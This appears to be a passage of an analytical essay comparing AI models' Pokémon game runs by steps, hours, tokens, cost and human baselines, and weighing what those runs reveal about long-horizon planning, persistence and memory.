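The last row comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which mentions the win in passing and gives no step count or completion time.

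### Where the figures conflict

The step count for Opus 4.7 is the least certain number. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) puts it at about 112,000. The main account of the win gives no total, but it reports that Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps in the Cinnabar Mansion, so someone may have confused the two. The total is still possible, since 112,000 steps would take roughly a month at Opus 4.5's early pace of about 22 seconds per step.

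Planned Obsolescence is also the source of the 50-hour figure for Fable 5, which Anthropic's announcement didn't include. This figure is easier to believe because scaling up Hu's independent run, which covered about a tenth of the story, gives about 68 hours for the whole game.

A viewer put Gemini 3 Pro's time in *Crystal* at 424.5 hours, which works out to 63 seconds per turn. Karten and colleagues mention 173 hours for a game they don't name, which would mean 26 seconds per turn.

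The step count for Gemini 2.5 Pro's first run is too low because the counter started late. That run took 813 hours, though some accounts give 816. The second run took 406.5 hours, bringing the total to about 1,220. Fujinuma and colleagues mistakenly give 406.5 hours as the time "over two attempts".

Bradshaw estimated the 140 hours for Claude 3.7 from the early pace of the model's third public run, about 14 seconds per action. By the counts in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, the model averaged about 19 seconds per action over a later stretch of roughly 500 hours. At that pace, the test would have taken 180 hours.

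### What each unit measures

A step is one decision. Step counts are easy to collect, but they don't measure how long the model thought or how far the character moved. Average step times range from 13 seconds for Fable 5 in Hu's run of *Sapphire* to about 94 seconds for GPT-5.

Button presses track what happens in the game more closely than steps do. A model presses about ten buttons to walk ten squares, whether it does so in one step or ten. But a navigation tool also presses buttons, so a low count may reflect good route-finding code. Published accounts of the full runs rarely include the total number of presses.

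Completion time in hours measures what a viewer experiences, including slow servers and outages as well as play. It doesn't show how much of the thinking a model did itself. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that the small decision model Jev finished in under a week, about as long as GPT-5 took, but Jev chose from a list of options and Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends.

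Token counts measure how much text a model reads and writes, so they are closer to the amount of computing, but they depend heavily on the harness. OpenAI found this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it used the same model with both setups, so the result is good evidence that the harness affects token counts.

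Cost depends on the number of tokens used and their price, which differs between companies and changes over time. It can also change by a different proportion than the step count. Claude 3.7 took about 5,000 steps to earn its first badge in *Red*, while Fable 5 took 1,785 in *FireRed*. At the two rates for early models in *Research Notes*, 5,000 steps would have cost between $75 and $150. Fable 5's first badge cost $65.40, so the cost may have fallen by as little as 13 percent even though the number of steps fell by almost two-thirds.

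Frames measure only time inside the game. If the game waits, a model could deliberate for a week and still set a record.

A frame count also depends on where the model started. The edited recordings of *Blue* were all near 395 percent of the human record, but Opus 5's original recording was already at 396 percent.

### From steps to minutes

Two completed runs from the table show how much the choice of unit matters. GPT-5 took 6,470 steps over about seven days, according to TechRadar. Seven days is 10,080 minutes:

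10,080 ÷ 6,470 ≈ 1.56 minutes per step

Gemini's second run took 36,801 steps in 406.5 hours, or 24,390 minutes:

24,390 ÷ 36,801 ≈ 0.66 minutes per step

Gemini took 5.7 times as many steps as GPT-5 but only 2.4 times as long, because each GPT-5 step took about 2.35 times as long as a Gemini step. The seven-day figure is rounded, but an error of half a day would only change the time ratio to 2.3 or 2.6.

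Neither ratio measures how much better GPT-5 plays, because its harness may have allowed more movement per step and OpenAI's servers may have been faster or slower than Google's. The 2.4 ratio is still the relevant one for someone who wants the game finished.

### Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7

A commenter on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* thinks Opus 4.7's longer button sequences saved it a huge number of steps, but that it probably used more button presses than Opus 4.6.

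A newer model can take fewer steps than an older one while pressing more buttons, if it makes more presses per step. In a hypothetical case, Opus 4.6 crosses part of the game in 12,000 presses at two per step, while Opus 4.7 wanders more and needs 16,000 presses at four per step. Opus 4.7 would take 4,000 steps to Opus 4.6's 6,000, so it would appear a third more efficient despite pressing a third more buttons.

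Dividing by the number of presses wouldn't fully fix the comparison. The commenter points out that Hershey presumably allowed longer sequences because Opus 4.7 could make better use of them. Older models with the same freedom might have made more mistakes and slowed down. Counting only presses would give the newer model no credit for its skill in planning eight presses correctly.

### Milestone charts

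Charts of these runs usually list the milestones in a fixed order and show a line that rises as the model reaches them. This works for the first few towns, but later a model can leave one task unfinished and do another, which makes it unclear where to plot its progress.

Suppose a model enters Silph Co. at step 10,000, gives up, finishes the Safari Zone at step 20,000 and clears Silph Co. at step 30,000. If the chart lists Silph Co. first, it has to either show the Safari Zone before the milestone below it, which breaks the line, or delay credit for the Safari Zone until step 30,000, which makes the model look stuck for 20,000 steps even though it was making progress.

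Opus 4.7 switched tasks particularly often. The same commenter plotted its raw step data and found that it frequently entered a dungeon and completed other tasks before finishing the dungeon. The published chart rises smoothly, and the commenter couldn't tell how its maker had done this. A table with separate entry and exit times for each dungeon would avoid the problem.

The companies' own charts from spring 2025 were hard to compare because they used different axes. Google's chart showed Gemini at about 485 hours when the stream's timer, which had started late, read about 440.

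### How much could be luck

Nearly every row of the table describes a single run. Claude 3.7's two best-documented times in Mt. Moon, 78 and 69 hours, are fairly close, but it later returned to the cave and got stuck again, so even this one model had no typical time there.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's repeated runs of the start of *Emerald*, which took between about 6 and 21 hours on one harness, give a better measure of how much luck affects completion times. If every time in that range were equally likely, two runs by the same model would differ by a factor of two or more about 15 percent of the time. A twofold lead in a single pair of runs therefore suggests that one model is faster, but doesn't establish it.

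Luck should partly average out over a full game, because a model that is unlucky in one cave may be lucky in the next. This happens less when a model spends most of its steps in one or two places. Opus 4.5 spent about 70 percent of its steps in two buildings, and its time in each ended when it found a single key.

Bradshaw's estimate of about a year for ten full playthroughs was reasonable in April 2025, since ten consecutive runs of 813 hours would take 339 days. Ten runs would take ten weeks at GPT-5's pace, and about three weeks at 50 hours each. Running several games at once would shorten this further. Time is no longer much of an obstacle, but cost still is, since ten runs of *FireRed* would cost tens of thousands of dollars at Hu's estimate of a few thousand each.

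### The human baseline

Most comparisons with people use 26 hours for *Pokémon Red*, a figure from HowLongToBeat, a website where players report their own times. Readers of *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* objected to calling this the average human's time. One wrote that it describes dedicated players who finished the game and recorded their times, and doubted that even half of all Pokémon players finish.

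Bradshaw conceded part of this but defended the 26-hour figure, arguing that people who put in enough effort to finish are a reasonable comparison because Claude keeps trying and knows as much about the game as a devoted fan, while many people who don't finish simply lose interest. The critic replied that the figure still leaves out people who tried hard and failed, and probably those too embarrassed to report a slow time, which would make it too low.

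Readers also disagreed about which people belong in the comparison. One suggested people who have never played a video game, since nobody had trained Claude on this one. Another suggested someone who has read everything on the internet about Pokémon, and a third joked that this person should also have no hands or eyes. Designers test games on people until players stop getting stuck, so the games suit human habits and eyesight in ways that are easy to overlook.

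The dispute over the baseline made little difference in 2025, when Gemini's second run took about 16 times as long as the 26-hour baseline and 10 times as long as the 40-hour one. It matters more for Fable 5, whose 50 hours are nearly twice the 26-hour baseline but only a quarter more than the 40-hour one.

Karten and colleagues timed human players themselves instead of using self-reported times. This gives a sounder baseline, but only for the route to the first gym in *Emerald*.

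Planned Obsolescence proposes comparing the amount of computation used instead of the time taken. It estimates that a ten-year-old's brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, while a leading model needs perhaps 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token. It concludes that Claude seems significantly more efficient than a ten-year-old at learning the game.

By these estimates, 26 hours of a child's play equal about 230 million tokens. Fable 5 almost certainly wrote fewer tokens than that, but it may have processed more, because a harness resends much of the same text every turn. Gemini 3 Pro's run of *Crystal* involved 1.88 billion tokens, about eight times the child's total, though *Crystal* is longer and servers can reuse earlier processing of repeated text. The comparison also leaves out the computing used to train the model and the child's ten years of experience. The estimates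 are too rough to determine whether the child or the model is more efficient.

### Forecasts of Claude's win

Early forecasts were much too optimistic. Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, opened the question *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* on March 11, 2025. In an early snapshot, the median forecast was July 13, 2025, with half of the probability between June 12 and September 4. Forecasters gave a 4.9 percent chance that Claude would not win by the end of 2025. Claude won in May 2026, about ten months after the median date.

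Only five people had contributed to that forecast. In a later snapshot with eight forecasters, the Metaculus estimate had moved past the end of 2025, the latest date the question allowed. A follower of the stream who had been keeping forecasters informed took some of the blame for the early optimism.

The forecasters had just seen a large jump between Claude models and probably expected progress to continue at that rate, but the next four models got no further in the story.

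Forecasters did much better on the 2026 question. From February on, they mostly expected a win in May or June. Their task was also easier by then. Claude had already reached Victory Road, so they had to predict how long it would take to get through one cave rather than how a model would handle half a game it had never seen.

In March 2025, a reader of Bradshaw's article predicted that a language model would finish *Red* in under three months. Gemini finished *Blue* within that time, in early May, though with a much stronger harness than Claude's.

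The creator of the prediction market *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* refused to count Gemini's win because Zhang had added the boulder solver partway through the run. The creator later said that an autonomous run with its helpers in place from the start could count.

In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence gave AI about an 80 percent chance of playing Pokémon, or a similarly hard game, as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year, using a harness that gave no more help than the Claude stream's. In August it judged that this had already happened, based on the wins by Opus 4.7 and Fable 5. Fable 5's win is much better evidence, since Opus 4.7 was far slower than a child.

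### Which comparisons are sound

The most reliable comparisons are between successive models that played the same game with the same stream developer and harness, though few pairs in the table meet all these conditions. When a pair does, a step means nearly the same thing in both runs, and the developer's skill can't explain a difference in results.

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 allow something close to a controlled comparison, since both played *Red* on Hershey's stream and the published accounts describe no major change to the harness between them. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about a seventh as many steps. That difference is well beyond the threefold spread of Sonnet 4.5's times in *Emerald*, so luck alone probably doesn't explain it, but the true ratio could easily be four or ten rather than seven.

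The *Crystal* race between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro is a similarly good comparison, although each model could build its own tools. o3 and GPT-5 also shared a game and a developer, but it isn't known whether they used the same harness, and GPT-5 was only about twice as fast in hours.

The table supports only coarse comparisons between companies. It shows that several companies' models could finish a Pokémon game by 2026 and that the best completion times had fallen from weeks to days. It is not enough to rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both finished *FireRed* from the screen alone. OpenAI found in an experiment that two harness settings can triple a score, and neither company has published the harness, the steps and the number of attempts together.

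## What the runs show about long-horizon planning

Step counts and completion times measure how fast a model finished, not how well it planned. A model with a good plan can lose weeks because it can't see a switch, and one with a bad plan can get lucky. The play logs are better evidence because planning involves several skills, which appear differently in the logs.

To get through Victory Road, a player has to choose that goal and split it into smaller ones, such as getting the move Strength. It helps to pick up things that will be useful later and to train the team along the way. The player also has to notice when an approach keeps failing and try another.

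| Part of planning | Best evidence for | Best evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a goal | Fable 5 listed most of the coming errands in *Sapphire* | Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours looking for Tea |
| Splitting it into subgoals | Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the errands for Flash | Opus 4.5 never worked out the Cinnabar Mansion's switches |
| Foreseeing later needs | Fable 5 planned for the first gym in advance | Opus 4.5 left the Gold Teeth behind |
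| Pursuing two goals at once | Opus 4.7 kept track of several unfinished dungeons | Claude 3.7 could train or travel, but not both |
| Noticing failure and changing course | Opus 4.5 crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps | Opus 4.5 circled Erika's gym for about 8,000 steps |

### Choosing and dividing goals

The prompt states the final goal, and the game's guards and locked doors limit what the player can do next. Within those limits, newer models usually chose a sensible next goal. This is weak evidence of planning, because they often remembered the plot. For example, when Fable 5 wrote down the parcel errand 141 turns early, Hu attributed this to recall rather than foresight.

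The models' worst choices of goal mostly came from false beliefs about what the game required. They could stick to a goal, since Gemini spent hours searching for Tea and Claude 3.7 spent hours searching for the captain of the S.S. Anne.

Gemini's work to teach a Pokémon Flash is better evidence that a model can break a goal into steps. *Gemini 2.5* describes how the model had to earn the HM and find a Pokémon that could learn the move, so it caught a Pikachu in Viridian Forest. Before it could teach the move, it also had to put another Pokémon into storage to make room for the Pikachu on its team. Gemini completed the sequence despite interruptions from battles and long walks.

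Gemini had help with this. Guides describe the same errands, and Zhang's harness showed the model a list of its goals at every turn. The example therefore shows that Gemini could fill in such a list and work through it, but not that it would have remembered the purpose of the trip without one.

Opus 4.5 had much more trouble dividing the Cinnabar Mansion into subgoals than it did with errands. A model can move on once an errand is done, but in the Mansion, pressing a switch could undo a subgoal it had already reached.

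### Preparing for later and doing two things at once

In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro started with Charmander, a fire Pokémon, and lost to Misty, the second gym leader, who uses water Pokémon. It then spent more than 24 hours training a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, both strong against water. They gained about 25 levels in total, and Gemini won the rematch. At the pace of either of its full runs, that was over 2,000 steps of preparation for one battle.

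This is a good example of coherence over a long task, as Google's researchers say, but it is weaker evidence of foresight because Gemini trained only after losing. Opus 4.7 likewise bought healing items after its first loss to the Champion. A defeat gives the model a specific problem to solve, one that a player with foresight would have anticipated.

Claude 3.7 was also poor at combining goals. Bradshaw's friend observed that it could train its Pokémon or head for the next town, but couldn't do both efficiently. When its team was healthy, it fought a little, but it gave up on training once the team was moderately hurt. It also couldn't change its goal partway, for instance by deciding that the team was too weak to cross a cave but could gain some levels there before leaving.

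Opus 4.5 still rarely tried to do two things at once, and Gemini 3 Pro was similar. This is one of the most consistent weaknesses across companies and generations, but probably not one of the most serious, because a player who trains and travels separately still finishes the game. Most of the long stalls happened when a model was pursuing a single goal and couldn't reach it.

### Noticing failure

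Hershey saw progress here as early as Claude 3.7. He told Engadget that the model could act on a wrong guess for hours, but earlier models would "kind of go on doing that forever". Opus 4.5 was better still at noticing repetition in its recent history.

But a model that notices it is failing still has to find something better to do. At Erika's gym, Opus 4.5 varied its attempts, but for four days it tried almost nothing except getting through walls. One reader, who had played games as a child in a language they couldn't read, recalled that after about five similar failures they would get suspicious and start trying different things.

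Another reader watched Claude think for a long time, move one square up, think again and move back down, and wondered whether models need something like boredom. A bored person would walk as far as possible in every direction and try everything there. The idea fits Claude's behavior in Mt. Moon, where it kept testing a wall it had marked as impassable in its notes. A harness could imitate boredom by prompting the model for a new approach after a set number of failed attempts at the same place.

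Changing course is only useful if the new plan makes sense. Claude's deliberate blackouts in Mt. Moon, which Engadget called one of its "more novel solutions", were based on a false belief and kept returning Claude to the wrong side of the cave.

### The Gold Teeth

Opus 4.5's trip to the Safari Zone involved nearly every part of planning. To cross Victory Road and reach the Elite Four, a player has to push boulders using Strength. The warden of the Safari Zone gives the player the HM for Strength in exchange for his Gold Teeth, which are lying on the ground in the park. The player therefore has to pick up an item whose main use comes several towns later.

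Claude explored the Safari Zone methodically and got Surf in about 8,000 steps, but it ignored the Gold Teeth nearby and left. It then spent 112,000 steps in the Cinnabar Mansion before realizing that it needed to go back. Its notes from the first visit helped it reach the Gold Teeth quickly.

| Part of the task | Result |
|---|---|
| Knowing that the teeth can be traded for Strength | Worked |
| Picking them up while nearby | Failed |
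| Checking for missing items before leaving | Failed |
| Realizing later that Strength was missing | Worked, but very late |
| Finding the way back | Worked |

The mistake went uncorrected for more than 112,000 steps, but Claude would have had to get through the Mansion anyway, so the mistake added only one extra trip. This is partly because the Gold Teeth stay where they are, and a player with enough money can always pay to re-enter the Safari Zone.

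One follower of the stream fairly called this a clear failure of long-term planning, but planning was not the only problem. Opus 4.5 ignored items almost everywhere and may not have recognized this one. Still, it knew about the trade. A good planner that had trouble recognizing items would have written "find the Gold Teeth" on a list and kept searching, or at least noticed on the way out that the task was unfinished.

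The same follower thought that many earlier models could never have recovered from such a mistake. That is plausible for Claude 3.7, which rarely reread its notes. But no earlier Claude had reached the Safari Zone. Gemini 2.5 Pro had collected both HMs in each of its full runs, though it had a much better map.

A developer could test foresight by saving the game at the park's exit, when the model has Surf but hasn't picked up the Gold Teeth, and asking it many times what it still needs there. If it usually named the teeth, it had the foresight but didn't use it during play. In that case, a routine check before leaving each area might prevent the mistake.

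### Opus 4.7 and hard dungeons

Opus 4.7 often left a dungeon that gave it trouble, did something else and came back later. One viewer described this as both a strength and a weakness, and the logs contain examples of each.

Leaving helps if the player needs something from elsewhere. It can also clear the model's context of failed attempts, which may be why Opus 4.5 found the tree at Erika's gym so soon after coming back. Opus 4.7 couldn't work out where to use its Card Key in Silph Co., left, and solved the problem on a later visit.

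Leaving a dungeon doesn't help if everything the player needs is already inside. The model has to walk out and back, and it may forget part of what it learned. The viewer thought Opus 4.7 could have solved several of the dungeons it left if it had stayed longer. Its needless trip to fetch Flash for Rock Tunnel is the clearest example.

A good planner would leave when it had reason to think something elsewhere would help. Opus 4.7 seems to have left mainly because it was having difficulty. This rule is crude but better than staying indefinitely, which had used up tens of thousands of Opus 4.5's steps.

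Bradshaw's friend had the impression that Opus 4.7 was slightly more stubborn than Opus 4.6, which seems to contradict the viewer's account. The two may have been watching for different things, since a model can repeat one tactic for a long time and still be quick to abandon a dungeon. Both were also judging by eye, so it would help to count how many steps each model spent in a dungeon before leaving it unsolved.

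The habit may have mattered less in Victory Road. With all eight badges won, the model had little left to do elsewhere, and without Dig it had no quick way out. It stayed with one boulder puzzle for nearly a day and solved it.

Opus 4.7 switched between dungeons rather than working on two at once, so it had to remember which ones it had left unfinished and go back to them. It did this well enough to complete the game, whereas Claude 3.7 sometimes marked unfinished tasks as done.

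### Was executive function the missing piece?

In March 2025, Bradshaw argued that Claude was good at short-term reasoning but lacked executive function, by which he and a friend meant the ability to set goals, prioritize them and direct attention. The friend thought the average squirrel was better at this than most language models. Their main evidence was the third public run, where a better memory system hadn't stopped Claude from using the blackout strategy.

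One reader, who had been stuck in the hero's house as a child, replied that people get stuck in the same ways. For example, adults who don't play video games often get stuck in tutorials. People can also ask someone or search the internet, which Claude couldn't do. The reader suggested looking at memory, vision and executive function separately, and guessed that Claude's executive function might already be as good as a person's. Its memory, especially for images, seemed worse than a six-year-old's.

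Bradshaw answered that people are much better at getting unstuck, because they try new things and learn from their mistakes. Another reader doubted that internet access would help much, because Claude could get lost in irrelevant information. The PokéAgent organizers later had trouble with wikis, which gave this doubt some support.

Later runs mostly support the view that memory and vision were to blame. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Blue* with a harness that made up for its poor vision and mapping. Opus 4.7 got through the last cave largely because it could recognize the switches. Anthropic also tested memory in *Slay the Spire*, a card game played over many battles. Access to files for notes improved Fable 5's results three times as much as those of the older Opus 4.8. Notes are therefore more useful to a model that can use them well, which makes memory hard to separate from executive function.

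Gemini's win also doesn't rule out a weakness in executive function, because its goal list, critic and pathfinder helped with planning and staying on task too. In March 2025, one of Bradshaw's readers had proposed a similar division of labor, with separate contexts for battles, navigation and long-term planning. The reader thought Claude planned fairly well from a clean context but got overwhelmed as the context filled up. Another reader offered to bet that separate contexts wouldn't work, but Gemini's pathfinder soon showed that they could work for navigation.

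The blackout strategy remains the best evidence for Bradshaw's view. Claude had the notes it needed until it deleted them, and even with better vision it might not have known which side of the cave it was on. It lacked the habit of checking an important conclusion before acting on it. That habit is part of executive function, but lacking it is a much narrower problem than being unable to plan.

Bradshaw also thought that human-level AI within two years would probably require a new paradigm. Claude finished *Red* 14 months later and *FireRed* a month after that, still by reading a screenshot, writing its reasoning and keeping notes. *On getting unstuck* attributes the progress to many gradual improvements. Anthropic hasn't published everything about how it trained these models, so a new method could have contributed, but nothing in the public record suggests a single sudden breakthrough.

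### Coherence, persistence and a forgiving game

*Gemini 2.5* lists the Misty rematch, the HM errands, the Safari Zone and the hidden keys under long-horizon task coherence. These tasks require a model to keep a goal through thousands of actions. But Gemini's long search for Tea also required coherence. A model that keeps pursuing its goals will also keep pursuing bad ones unless something makes it reconsider.

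For Opus 4.5, some viewers gave most of the credit to persistence. A simple calculation shows how far persistence can go in a game like this. Suppose a game has 100 obstacles and a model has a 95 percent chance of passing each one on any attempt. If a single failure ended the game, the model would finish only about 0.6 percent of the time:

0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.006

A model that can retry as often as it likes will eventually finish, and it needs only about 105 attempts on average. But if its chance of passing one of the obstacles is 0.1 percent, that obstacle alone takes 1,000 attempts on average, far more than all the others combined. Opus 4.5's run looked roughly like this, with about 70 percent of its steps in two buildings.

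One commenter made a related argument that Pokémon doesn't test long-term planning. The player can't lose a badge or undo a victory over a gym leader, so a model that can handle each obstacle in isolation will "fail upwards". The game has already divided the long task into short ones and put them in a workable order. On this view, a run tests whether a model can solve a series of separate problems, but not whether it can break down a large problem by itself.

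The argument is mostly right about the badges, but it understates how hard the game is. A player can run out of money for the Safari Zone or throw away a useful item. Bradshaw's friend originally claimed that random button presses had beaten the game, but Bradshaw withdrew the claim after readers pointed out that those attempts had relied on human help. Random play would take an extremely long time. Even with the game's structure and unlimited retries, a player has to make reasonable choices most of the time to finish.

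### Pokémon and real work

Opus 4.5 was very good at programming while it was stuck in Silph Co. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, one customer says the model reorganized code across two codebases with three coordinated agents. Another says its office agents reached their best performance after four rounds of improving themselves, a level other models hadn't matched after ten. Anthropic chose these comments to promote the model, but programmers following the stream were also impressed.

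One of them suggested that Opus 4.5 did so much better at work because the programmer read its long text files of plans and notes and made small corrections before it continued. With this feedback, it could write a thousand lines of good code in a day. On the stream, the model relied on notes that nobody corrected. It also had to read pictures, which the programmer had never needed Claude to do for a serious project.

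The game designers' choice of feedback matters too. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* presents an argument by Julian Togelius and colleagues that programming is a kind of game, with clear rules, defined goals and immediate feedback from tests. A program that needs a missing file usually stops with an error that names the file, but Pokémon gave Claude no warning when it left the Safari Zone without the Gold Teeth.

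Togelius finds it paradoxical that a language model can write a playable game from one prompt but can't play one. In NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, he says of the models he tested on an updated benchmark of games, "They absolutely suck. All of them." He and his colleagues attribute successes at well-known games largely to scaffolding built for each game, and say performance drops sharply without it. Zhang had similarly credited Gemini's lead over Claude to a better framework.

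Fable 5's win in *FireRed* has since weakened the point about scaffolding, at least for a famous game. The evidence still better supports the argument about unfamiliar games. Togelius and colleagues propose that a general game player should learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. In the fan-made *Team Rocket Edition*, Fable 5 hadn't finished the first mission after nearly nine hours, although Hu's turn limit then ended the run.

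Researchers often describe a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Pokémon fits this scale badly. A full game of *Red* takes a person about 26 hours, but it consists of many shorter tasks, and the player keeps most of the progress after a failure. In the same number of turns, Fable 5 got about three times as far in *FireRed* as in *Team Rocket Edition*, measured in human playing time. Finishing *Red* therefore doesn't mean that a model can complete a 26-hour programming job, and Opus 4.5's failure to finish didn't mean that it was bad at shorter jobs.

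The runs probably show mostly how a model performs without supervision. In 2025, Bradshaw's friend guessed that Claude would have gotten ten times as far with a little human guidance once an hour, or about every 250 actions. Opus 4.5 might have needed even less, since one sentence about the Card Key could have saved it most of its 50,000 steps in Silph Co. Such a model can be very useful to someone who checks its work daily, but it can still waste months when left alone.

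Readers disagreed about whether a test should measure what a model can do alone or what it can do with help. One argued that it doesn't matter what a model can do alone if companies will always deploy it with good tools and human help. Another replied that people take driving tests and job interviews with little help, even though they will have colleagues later. Both kinds of test are useful, but a company deciding how much to supervise a model needs the kind with little help, because a run in which the developer steps in can't show how long the model would have stayed stuck.

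Forecasters also disagreed about how much weight to give the runs. Some readers of Bradshaw's first article took Claude's failures as strong evidence that language models were far from human-level AI. One reader predicted that a model would soon finish *Red* and that everyone who had changed their forecasts because of the stream would have to change them back. The commenter who thought the game too forgiving wrote that even a win by Claude 3.7 at its release would not have changed their forecast. Hershey also had doubts, telling Engadget that a tiny set of new skills might be enough for Claude to win and that the test would then no longer be very interesting.
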